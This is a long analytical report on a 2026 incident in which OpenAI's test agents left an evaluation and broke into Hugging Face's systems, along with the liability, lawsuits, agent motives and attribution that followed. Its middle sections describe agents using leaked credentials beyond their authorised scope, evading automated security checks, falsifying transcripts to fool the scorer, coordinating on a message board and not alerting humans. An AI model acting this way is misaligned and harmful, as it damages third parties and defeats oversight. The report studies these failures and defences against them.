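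Some scholars doubt that the law of employers and representatives fits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone with authority to act for another person. It quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's view that this body of law "ceases to be useful at precisely the point" where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. But it also raises the possibility that legal agency is a matter of degree, in which case the rules would suit more autonomous systems better.

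*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) says that Ayres and Balkin apply a "duck test", in which software counts as an agent because it looks and acts like one. This criticism applies more to their title than to their proposal. They say that programs are not the responsible actors. The duties they describe, to train, supervise and design programs with care, fall directly on people and companies and would apply even if no court ever called software an agent.

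### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless. A company that uses explosives pays for the damage they cause even if it did everything properly. In the AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says some people want the same rule for a company whose agent breaks out and causes damage. Others would first ask whether the company was negligent or had an accident it could not have foreseen.

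Weil belongs to the first group. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* summarises his argument that developing the most advanced AI is in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals. The owner of a tiger traditionally pays for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, also used a tiger to explain the AI incidents, but the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying the owner is responsible "for not putting a lock on that cage". This is a negligence standard, under which a developer that took adequate precautions would owe nothing.

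In the invented example, before the first escape, the separate server costs $500,000 and the company could expect to lose $385,000 without it. The company is therefore not negligent if it does without the server, and outsiders would have to bear the $20 million loss if an agent got out. Strict liability would shift that loss to the company and so affect whether the test is worth running at all, but the company would still have no financial reason to buy the server. In negligence cases, courts seldom consider whether the test should have been run, although Ayres and Balkin think that companies should also answer for choosing to use AI in the first place.

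Current law probably would not allow this. Under the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Testing powerful models for their ability to hack is certainly uncommon, but the harm so far has not been physical. OpenAI's own test after the incident also suggested that ChatGPT's ordinary setup could prevent most such attacks. If that is right, ordinary care removes most of the danger, and negligence is the better fit. Ordinary use of agents is even less likely to qualify, because millions of people may soon have one to manage their mail.

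Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A company that had to pay for every accident in tests like those of 2026 might test less and release models it understood less well. Good testing largely benefits other people, so companies may do too little of it if they must bear all of the costs. Calo also thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

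Another objection is that liability rules would differ from state to state. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws because he feared these differences would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thought it too early to rely on existing civil law while the norms of AI are so new. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that a moratorium would replace accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier's point about new norms is a good objection to negligence liability, since a court can't easily say what a careful developer does if developers themselves don't agree. It hardly affects strict liability, which doesn't require the court to decide whether the developer was careful.

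A victim may not need strict liability to get around the difficulty of proving what happened inside a model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. A judge might similarly infer that something was wrong with a test environment from the fact that agents left it and spent days inside another company's systems. The operator, which holds the records, would then have to explain what happened.

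### Product liability and the new European directive

Product liability applies to goods with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. Ayres and Balkin regard it as the best comparison for a badly designed or trained AI program. A court would weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, and a warning would not excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have improved.

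American law judges whether a product was defective when the company sold or distributed it, which makes product liability harder to apply to the cases that arose in testing. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, and it ran the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Product liability would be easier to apply if that meant supplying the model to customers, but the model got out of a test and OpenAI did not put it on the market.

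The European Union's new product-liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software as a product. Member states have to apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proving these things excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link. Axios expects the directive to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

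The directive would have been little help to Hugging Face, though, because only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A company could therefore not claim for a production database that an agent deleted, although a person might be able to claim for family photographs that an assistant wiped. The directive also covers only products supplied commercially, so a model that never left its developer's laboratory would fall outside it. A business in either position would have to rely on national negligence law or a contract.

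### Developer, evaluator, operator and user

OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and run the agents in the July attack, so responsibility did not need to be divided. Other cases involve several parties. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's machines and harms another company. The business, the cloud provider and the model's developer could each blame one of the others.

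The most sensible approach is to ask what each party controlled. Ayres and Balkin apply this to companies that train a model, adapt it or offer it to the public, and base each company's duty on its role. A developer decides what a model learns and which safeguards come with it, so it would be the natural defendant if training had rewarded the model for breaking out of tests. Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to carry the main responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

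An evaluator controls the test. In Anthropic's incidents, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the tests, noticed the open connection. Anthropic decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good way to ensure that somebody repairs the fault but does not settle how a court should divide damages. The UK AI Security Institute bears more of the responsibility in its own case, because it chose to provide internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. However, a developer that hands over a model on those terms can still foresee some of the danger.

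The operator controls the run and is usually the only party that can stop it. This is the best argument for starting with the operator even where others share the blame. A cloud provider may know nothing about what its customers' agents are doing. But Ayres and Balkin would hold a host liable if a reasonable person would have known that the program might cause harm, so a provider that ignored complaints about an agent would be more likely to be liable.

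Users generally have the least control. Ayres and Balkin expect them to take reasonable care with their requests and to check results for as long as the systems remain unreliable. Someone who asks an agent for a place in a gym class has little reason to expect it to remove another customer from the waiting list, but would have less of an excuse if it happened again. People who install an open-source agent at home are also its operators. They may have taken on duties they don't know about, and they have no company to pay for any harm.

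How liability is divided may matter less to the victim than to the defendants. In some US states, a victim harmed by several careless parties can collect full damages from any one of them, and that party can then seek the others' shares from them. This protects a victim like Hugging Face if one of the parties has no money, but it also gives victims a reason to sue the richest party first.

### The dispute over a liability exemption

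Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI laboratories a "liability exemption", which he said "is what they are asking for". The Los Angeles Times, which reported the remark, gives no details of the request he meant. Its report compares the coming dispute with the one over Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for material posted on their platforms.

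The comparison with Section 230 is a poor argument for an exemption, because Section 230 protects a company from liability for what other people write. In the July attack there was no other person, because OpenAI filled every role. Similar protection would make more sense in cases of misuse, where a customer deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, because the victim could sue the customer instead.

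Some rules fall between full liability and full exemption. Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour for copyright cases, which would give an AI company a defence if it had taken a set of reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They compare it with a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would remove the need to prove intent when AI breaks securities law, and would make the responsible person strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A similar rule for agents would spare the victim from proving carelessness and give the operator a reason to keep good records, since the operator would have to show what it had done. Its weakness is that somebody must keep the list of steps up to date, or a company could follow an old list that no longer suits its models.

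### The US inquiries and lawsuits

Hugging Face said in July that it would not take legal action for the time being. Tech Policy Press points out that a company that doesn't sue may still have recovered its losses privately. People other than the direct victim have brought the first cases, mostly under consumer-protection and unfair-competition laws. The table lists the main steps, except for the suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed in September.

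| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its records |
| October | California's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI |
| October | Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 2 November | Delaware's justice department | Investigative subpoena to OpenAI |
| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other organisations | Suit against five AI companies |
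| 16 November | California's attorney general | Suit against OpenAI |

The attorneys general wanted the records to include the notes an agent had left itself about escaping OpenAI's controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The Delaware department investigating OpenAI had approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

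The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source as saying that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information on privacy policies. It also plans to question senior executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records.

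California's suit is the most important of these actions. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. For the nuisance claim, California asks the court to weigh the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of the testing. This resembles the comparison in a negligence case, but the state can bring the nuisance claim even though the agents attacked a company.

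International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed attacks. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the July attack as a violation would raise that to only $1.75 million. The other remedies would be more serious for OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they include an order to change how the company works and to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices.

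OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first argument has limited use in a negligence case. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lacked radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. If every laboratory has identified the problem, each will also find it harder to call the next incident unforeseeable.

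The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Publishing this was responsible, but a plaintiff in a later case could use it to prove that OpenAI knew the risk.

The suit of 12 November covers more of the industry. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order rather than damages. They cite several of the smaller incidents, including the Medicare website and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which probably caused too little loss for anyone to sue over individually.

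As far as is known, none of these inquiries and lawsuits had led to a finding or ruling against the companies by December 2026. In California, no court had decided by mid-November whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance, as the state alleged.

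## The view that the agent's own aims have to be explained

What the agents were trying to do matters more for preventing the next attack than for deciding whether OpenAI was careless, which a court can do without asking about their aims. "Nobody intended it" describes only the humans, since hundreds of agents worked for days towards a goal that nobody had assigned to them. AI executives were already pressing OpenAI about the agents' aims in July, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one of their questions: "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

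According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has one chapter of lessons for each. The security failure explains how the agents could leave the test environment, and the alignment failure concerns why they tried to.

### What the agents understood

Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers on a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether the agents realised that they were doing something OpenAI did not want. The agents often wrote that they were. No agent in these transcripts concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". This makes it unlikely that the agents simply misread their instructions. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked a real company in Anthropic's test because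 it wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to.

Some agents noted the objection but continued anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another, quoted by OpenAI, called the use of a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized" but continued because its goal was to find a solution.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that noticed what another agent was doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI says that "some agents" walked away and quotes two of them, one of which wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Neither investigation counts the refusals, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, so at most 53 of them stayed out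 for any reason.

The refusals show that an agent in this position could recognise the problem and act on it, so the faulty test environment did not make every agent attack. They also make it harder to attribute a single aim to all the agents, since agents running on the same few models made opposite decisions.

Even the agents that attacked observed some limits. One found it could send email from the cloud application the agents had taken over, and considered politely asking the owner of a restricted dataset for access. It asked the other agents for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the exposed credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems. A third agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging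 Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds to do neither, but kept using its stolen credentials. These agents seem to have learned particular prohibitions, such as not deceiving strangers, without a general rule against entering other people's computers.

A scan of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. According to the AI that analysed these cases, some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

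Other agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files, or looked for ways around automated security checks. This would be good evidence of a guilty conscience in a human intruder, but Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people. The agents' attempts to falsify their own transcripts targeted the automated scorer.

Some of the agents' actions, such as giving up their own tasks to run experiments for the group, can't have been meant to improve their own scores. One agent that still had a very large computing budget hesitated, reasoned that its own prospects were close to nothing, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had not asked its agents to help one another in these tests, so the aim of helping the group came from somewhere other than their instructions.

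### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Bernard Montel, a technology executive at the security company Tenable, objects to this way of talking. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), he says that models have no agency, malice or free will and are "purely mathematical optimization engines". When an agent misbehaves, in his view, it is almost always doing what its makers optimised it to do, through a shortcut they failed to foresee. He thinks the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat, draws attention away from permissions and network isolation towards "sci-fi debates about moral alignment", and distracts regulators from enforcing liability.

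The security site WeLiveSecurity also rejects the word, and calls the July attack "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". Its argument is partly mistaken. It says that OpenAI had not fully set out the acceptable methods and had allowed the agents to cooperate, but the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. The conduct of OpenAI's staff before the attack supports this view better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In June, staff let a test continue after tracing suspicious traffic to it, and the agents' aims do not explain that decision.

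Calling an agent "rogue" does not always protect the company, because a company that knowingly runs a rogue agent is in a worse position than one that unknowingly runs a faulty program. OpenAI's critics use the word, as in the title of Atkins's article on the September lawsuit, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI doesn't use it in its August post on the incident, where it calls the models' behaviour "misaligned" and says that the incident "should never have occurred".

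Montel's more important claim is that agents only do what their makers optimised them to do. This conflates what training had rewarded with what the operator asked for, and in July the two differed. The agents broke their instructions, quite possibly because earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. If so, Montel is right about the cause, but he has explained the agents' aims without showing that they are irrelevant. His explanation also doesn't excuse the developer, who chose the rewards.

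Some of the critics also still use the idea of an agent's intent. WeLiveSecurity warns that agents working together may influence one another's "intent". *An AI Security Facepalm*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, blames OpenAI for reducing its models' refusals and failing to contain them, much as Montel might. But it also urges security teams to treat intent as something to secure, because "agents can pursue authorized goals through unauthorized means".

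*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also criticises OpenAI, but from the opposite side to Montel, who sees talk of alignment as a distraction from ordinary engineering. The essay objects that OpenAI treats alignment too much like a routine engineering matter, accepting that it has a problem but regarding it as "mostly prosaic".

### A test of intention for machines

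We can say what an agent intended without claiming that it has free will or acts from malice. In their paper on intention and instrumental goals, Ward and co-authors define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been secured by other means. The definition can cover means as well as final ends, since an agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else.

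Suppose somebody drives to a shop for milk and wears down their tyres. They would have stayed at home if they already had milk, so they intended to get milk. They would still have made the trip if the tyres were going to wear down anyway, so the wear was a side effect.

The same reasoning works for an agent that is deciding whether to attack. Let V be the value to the agent of knowing how the scorer works, p the probability that an attack would reveal this, and C the cost of the attack in effort and risk. The agent attacks if

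p × V > C

If someone gives the agent the information beforehand, the attack adds nothing, so the left side falls to zero and the agent does not attack. The agent therefore intended to get the information.

Agents with several reasons are harder to assess. Suppose that the attack would also yield credentials worth W for other projects. The agent now attacks if

p × V + W > C

If W is greater than C, the agent will attack even if it already has the information. The simple test would then imply that it never intended to get the information, although getting it was one of its reasons for attacking. To avoid this mistake, we can imagine giving the agent both things at once and ask whether it would still attack.

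### Would the July agents have attacked anyway?

The table applies the test to five outcomes of the July attack.

| Outcome | If the agents had secured it without attacking | Did they intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to Hugging Face | They would still have attacked | No, it was a side effect |
| The correct flag | Most already had it and attacked anyway | No |
| Access to private data and systems | They would have had no need to break in | Yes, mainly as a means |
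| Knowledge of how the scorer worked | Most would probably have stayed out | Yes, in most cases |
| Help for other agents | A few might have stayed out | Yes, in some cases |

The answer on the flag is the most certain, because it rests on what OpenAI found and not on an imagined case.

Suppose OpenAI had given every agent the scoring program on the morning of 11 July. The agents would have learned that their flags were enough, and an agent that wanted a high score would no longer have needed Hugging Face.

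The motive labels that Wijk and colleagues collected for 100 of the attackers broadly support this. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and would probably have stayed out. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These are harder to judge, although a solution was useful mostly for getting marks.

However, the 100 agents received 367 labels, an average of nearly four each. The two most common motives were wanting information about the scorer (97 agents) and wanting solutions or records (89 agents), so at least 86 agents must have had both. Most of the attackers therefore resemble the agent in the second formula, which had more than one reason to attack.

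Two agents' actions also fit the formula, since each stopped when it had less to gain. The agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack in the test. It seemed to lose interest after others looked for a connection and found none. Another agent prepared a risky experiment to learn more about the scorer, but cancelled it shortly before finishing. It was already more than 90% confident in its flag and thought the experiment was more likely to ruin its task than to help.

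Other agents fit this explanation less well. The one that first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine had no clear plan. It wrote that a search of one set of records had found nothing, but that other records might contain something new. It also wrote that it could "help broader ecosystem". On 12 July, agents downloaded a private dataset from CyberGym, the test that resembles ExploitGym. Less than eight hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had joined Hugging Face's internal network and were copying its private code. The dataset may have been useless to them, or access may have become a goal in its own right. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. The scoring program might not have stopped those agents.

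Most of the July agents probably would not have attacked if they had known how the scorer worked, but a minority might have. By this test, the agents intended to enter Hugging Face's systems but not to harm the company. For a human intruder, the intent to enter would be enough under the main US hacking law.

### Limits of the evidence

Nobody has run this experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The company had stopped all use of the model on 25 July. Somebody could still run it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

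Without an experiment, the answer depends heavily on what the agents wrote. Written reasoning may not show what drives behaviour, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated. Similarly, a July agent may have written that it wanted to understand the scorer even though it would have attacked any system within reach.

The labels may repeat the agents' own excuses. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them, and Wijk and colleagues noticed it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Outsiders can check only a little of this work. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish thirty of the more than 100 verbatim extracts of reasoning in their private report to the company, and had them paraphrase others.

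These doubts apply more to the agents' motives than to their understanding. If an agent writes that Hugging Face is outside its task, it has evidently connected the attack with the limits in its instructions. It is much less certain whether this affected what it did next.

Neither finding has an obvious legal use yet. No court is known to have recognised intent in software, and the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, says that hacking is a crime only if "you knowingly hack a website", and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear. The transcripts show something like knowledge on the program's part, but nobody can prosecute a program, so a court would have to attribute that knowledge to OpenAI.

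### Retraining, containment and the cost of the damage

The dispute matters most for the choice of remedy. Developers have to train agents differently if the main problem is what agents pursue, whereas operators have to build a stronger boundary if the main problem is a weak one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, prefers stronger boundaries. It considers it entirely wrong to base controls on predictions of a model's behaviour, because nobody can list everything a model might try, but an outside mechanism can limit what the model can do.

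This is convincing for tests like the one in July, because a properly isolated machine contains an agent whatever its aims are. Retraining alone would also have to work almost perfectly. If retraining had cut the share of agents willing to attack from over 90% to 1%, about five of the 533 on the message board would still have been willing, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first flaw.

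Containment helps less when an agent needs the internet to do its job. Isolating the OpenAI agent that got around a block on the Australian Medicare website would have prevented the intrusion but also its research. For tasks like this, it matters a great deal whether the agent treats a refusal as a reason to stop.

OpenAI is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks. It also now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. To address the human failure that WeLiveSecurity had in mind, staff should now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

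The dispute matters much less for who pays. Montel holds humans entirely responsible and divides liability between the developer, for defects in the model, and the business that deploys it, for the access it grants. A person who thinks agents have aims of their own can accept the same division, because an agent has no money and cannot be sued. The cause of those aims might affect how two companies divide the costs, but in July the developer and the operator were the same company. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. He made the request public on 25 July, a month before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on what the agents had been trying to achieve.

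## Tracing an agent's activity to its operator

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. It could ask OpenAI for computing resources on 25 July only because it had found out by then. Investigators developed their methods for attributing attacks in order to catch people.

### How investigators identify an intruder

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as work on three levels. Technical staff establish how the intruder got in. Analysts combine the technical findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Certainty usually declines from one level to the next, because investigators can often determine from log files how an intruder got in, but rarely the motive.

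Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than as something that either succeeds or fails, and argue that it improves as investigators draw on more kinds of evidence. Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US military and research networks that came to light in 1998, initially overwhelmed the FBI. Military analysts then combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff calls attribution tedious but notes that states have become better at it and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

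Most of the clues in the table come from Rid and Buchanan. The last column shows what can change when the intruder is an agent.

| Clue | What it can reveal about a human intruder | What can change with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and servers | Who rented or owned the machines, and links to earlier attacks | The agent works through services that belong to bystanders |
| Accounts | A name, an email address or a reused username | The agent uses credentials that strangers have exposed |
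| Tools and code | Links to a group that has used the same code before | Thousands of customers use the same model, which can write new code for each attack |
| Working hours | The intruder's time zone | The agent works day and night |
| Language | The intruder's native language | The model writes in many languages |
| Target and motive | Whether a criminal, a competitor or a spy would want the data | The agent wants the data for a reason that no human had |

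Many of these clues exist because people have routines and make slips. According to Rid and Buchanan, a US indictment of five Chinese army officers described control servers that ran during Shanghai business hours and were switched off for lunch. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that also appeared in an old post of his, which gave an email address containing his real name. An agent doesn't leave these particular clues, because it takes no lunch breaks and has no old posts.

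A careful spy could remove some of this evidence, and Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake. With an agent, the evidence can disappear even when nobody is trying to hide. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that the company had not arranged. They used other people's credentials and worked through a storage account and a cloud application that belonged to outsiders, as a professional spy might. Investigators who followed that trail would have reached more victims.

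Other clues were misleading. Rid and Buchanan explain that an intruder's efforts to avoid detection can reveal a fear of reprisal. The July agents disguised files, but this did not reveal such a fear. The attack also took place over a weekend, which human intruders may choose because fewer staff are at work. But nobody had picked a date for this attack, and OpenAI had restarted its tests on a Tuesday.

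The agents' methods would not have distinguished them from people either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intruder in July, "human or model", was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its moves. Tools can still help identify a group that keeps using them. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and Duqu, a later spying program, because the two shared rare code. AI weakens this clue for human groups as well. According to Lawfare, a site about security and law, a group called SilkParasite is likely to recover fairly quickly from the exposure of its malware because it now uses AI to speed up development.

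The target was a more useful clue, at least in hindsight. Rid and Buchanan associate stolen card numbers with criminals, product designs with competing companies and strategic plans with intelligence agencies. The July agents took credentials, private code and a restricted dataset, which looks like industrial espionage. But the dataset came from the CyberGym hacking test, and few people outside AI research would have much use for it. That would have narrowed the search to AI research, but the field includes a great many companies, laboratories and universities.

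### How two investigations met in July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July the company had investigated the attack by using AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours rather than the usual days. The tools reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, using large numbers of short-lived test environments. The system appeared to build on a harness for security research.

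Hugging Face had a nearly complete record of what the agents had done on its machines, but the record did not show who had started them. The company also did not know which model the agents ran on. It could not tell whether somebody had bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, or had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It reported the attack to law enforcement without naming a suspect.

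OpenAI read the disclosure as a customer and, according to OpenAI, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems. They linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. Agents attacking OpenAI itself had triggered the alert, six days after Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. If all the agents had stopped then, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice anything.

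OpenAI's staff then found that an earlier test run had involved a file on an outside storage service, which OpenAI doesn't name. They used the file to identify one account on the service. The account belonged to somebody else, but agents had used a leaked credential to store stolen material in it from 9 to 13 July. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials in the account's files and contacted Hugging Face again.

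The two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, still referred only to "the attacker".

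It is unclear whether Hugging Face could have used the hostname to identify OpenAI on its own, or when it found the name. Even if it found the name immediately, other explanations were possible. OpenAI was a customer, so its machines had ordinary reasons to connect to Hugging Face. An intruder already using other people's accounts might also have taken over an OpenAI server, making OpenAI another victim.

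Only OpenAI could rule out these explanations, because only OpenAI had records connecting the storage account to its own tests. Hugging Face's evidence confirmed the match, but Hugging Face could not have found the match from that evidence alone. The police could have demanded the storage service's records, which would probably have led first to the user whose credential had leaked, and then to whatever machine the agents had connected through.

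### The espionage campaign of 2025

Ten months earlier, Anthropic had traced an attack in the opposite direction, starting from the attackers' accounts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Because the attackers were using Claude, every request passed through Anthropic's systems, and the company did not have to wait for a victim to supply a clue.

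The agents did most of the work, but Anthropic's records also showed what the humans did. They entered the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

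Those approvals show that people intended the break-ins, but no such approvals are known from the July attack. A developer's records can therefore help to distinguish misuse from an action nobody instructed, as well as identify an account.

However, tracing an account to its user does not necessarily link the activity to a government. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) notes that Anthropic made this attribution with high confidence, but Anthropic's published report gives no evidence for the link to the state. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so outsiders had no earlier profile to compare it with.

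*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article published by the University of Melbourne, criticises Anthropic for releasing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has targeted them. Addresses could have helped, though a list of tools might not have helped much because the attackers mostly used common open-source ones. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the indicators. Rid and Buchanan accept that publishing evidence can expose sources and methods, but argue that more detail makes an attribution more credible and helps others improve it.

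Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives outsiders more details that could help identify an operator. It describes a group that had automated much of its spying on European governments and military intelligence targets in Ukraine. One member was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russian intelligence. A handle can help investigators identify the person who uses it. Rid and Buchanan recount how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected the handle "cpyy" to a named man, then used his online photographs to link him to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. They add that leading security firms disagree about how useful this kind of research into individuals is.

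### What speed can prove

At its peak, the 2025 campaign involved several operations per second, which Anthropic treats as proof that an AI was doing the work and not just advising a person. That inference is sound, but the speed doesn't help identify the agent's owner. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, evidence that is equally likely whoever owned the agent doesn't change the probability that any particular suspect did.

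Suppose an investigator has records of 10,000 solved intrusions. All the figures here are invented.

| Who was behind the intrusion | All cases | Very fast | Very fast, with an AI company's hostname in the victim's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person using ordinary scripts | 8,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Criminals' agents | 1,000 | 800 | 8 |
| A state's agents | 500 | 400 | 4 |
| The AI company's own test agents | 500 | 400 | 200 |
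| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 216 |

In this example, 80% of agents work very fast, compared with 5% of people. Agents were behind 2,000 of the 10,000 intrusions, so before the investigator looks at the speed of a new case, the odds that an agent was involved are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates:

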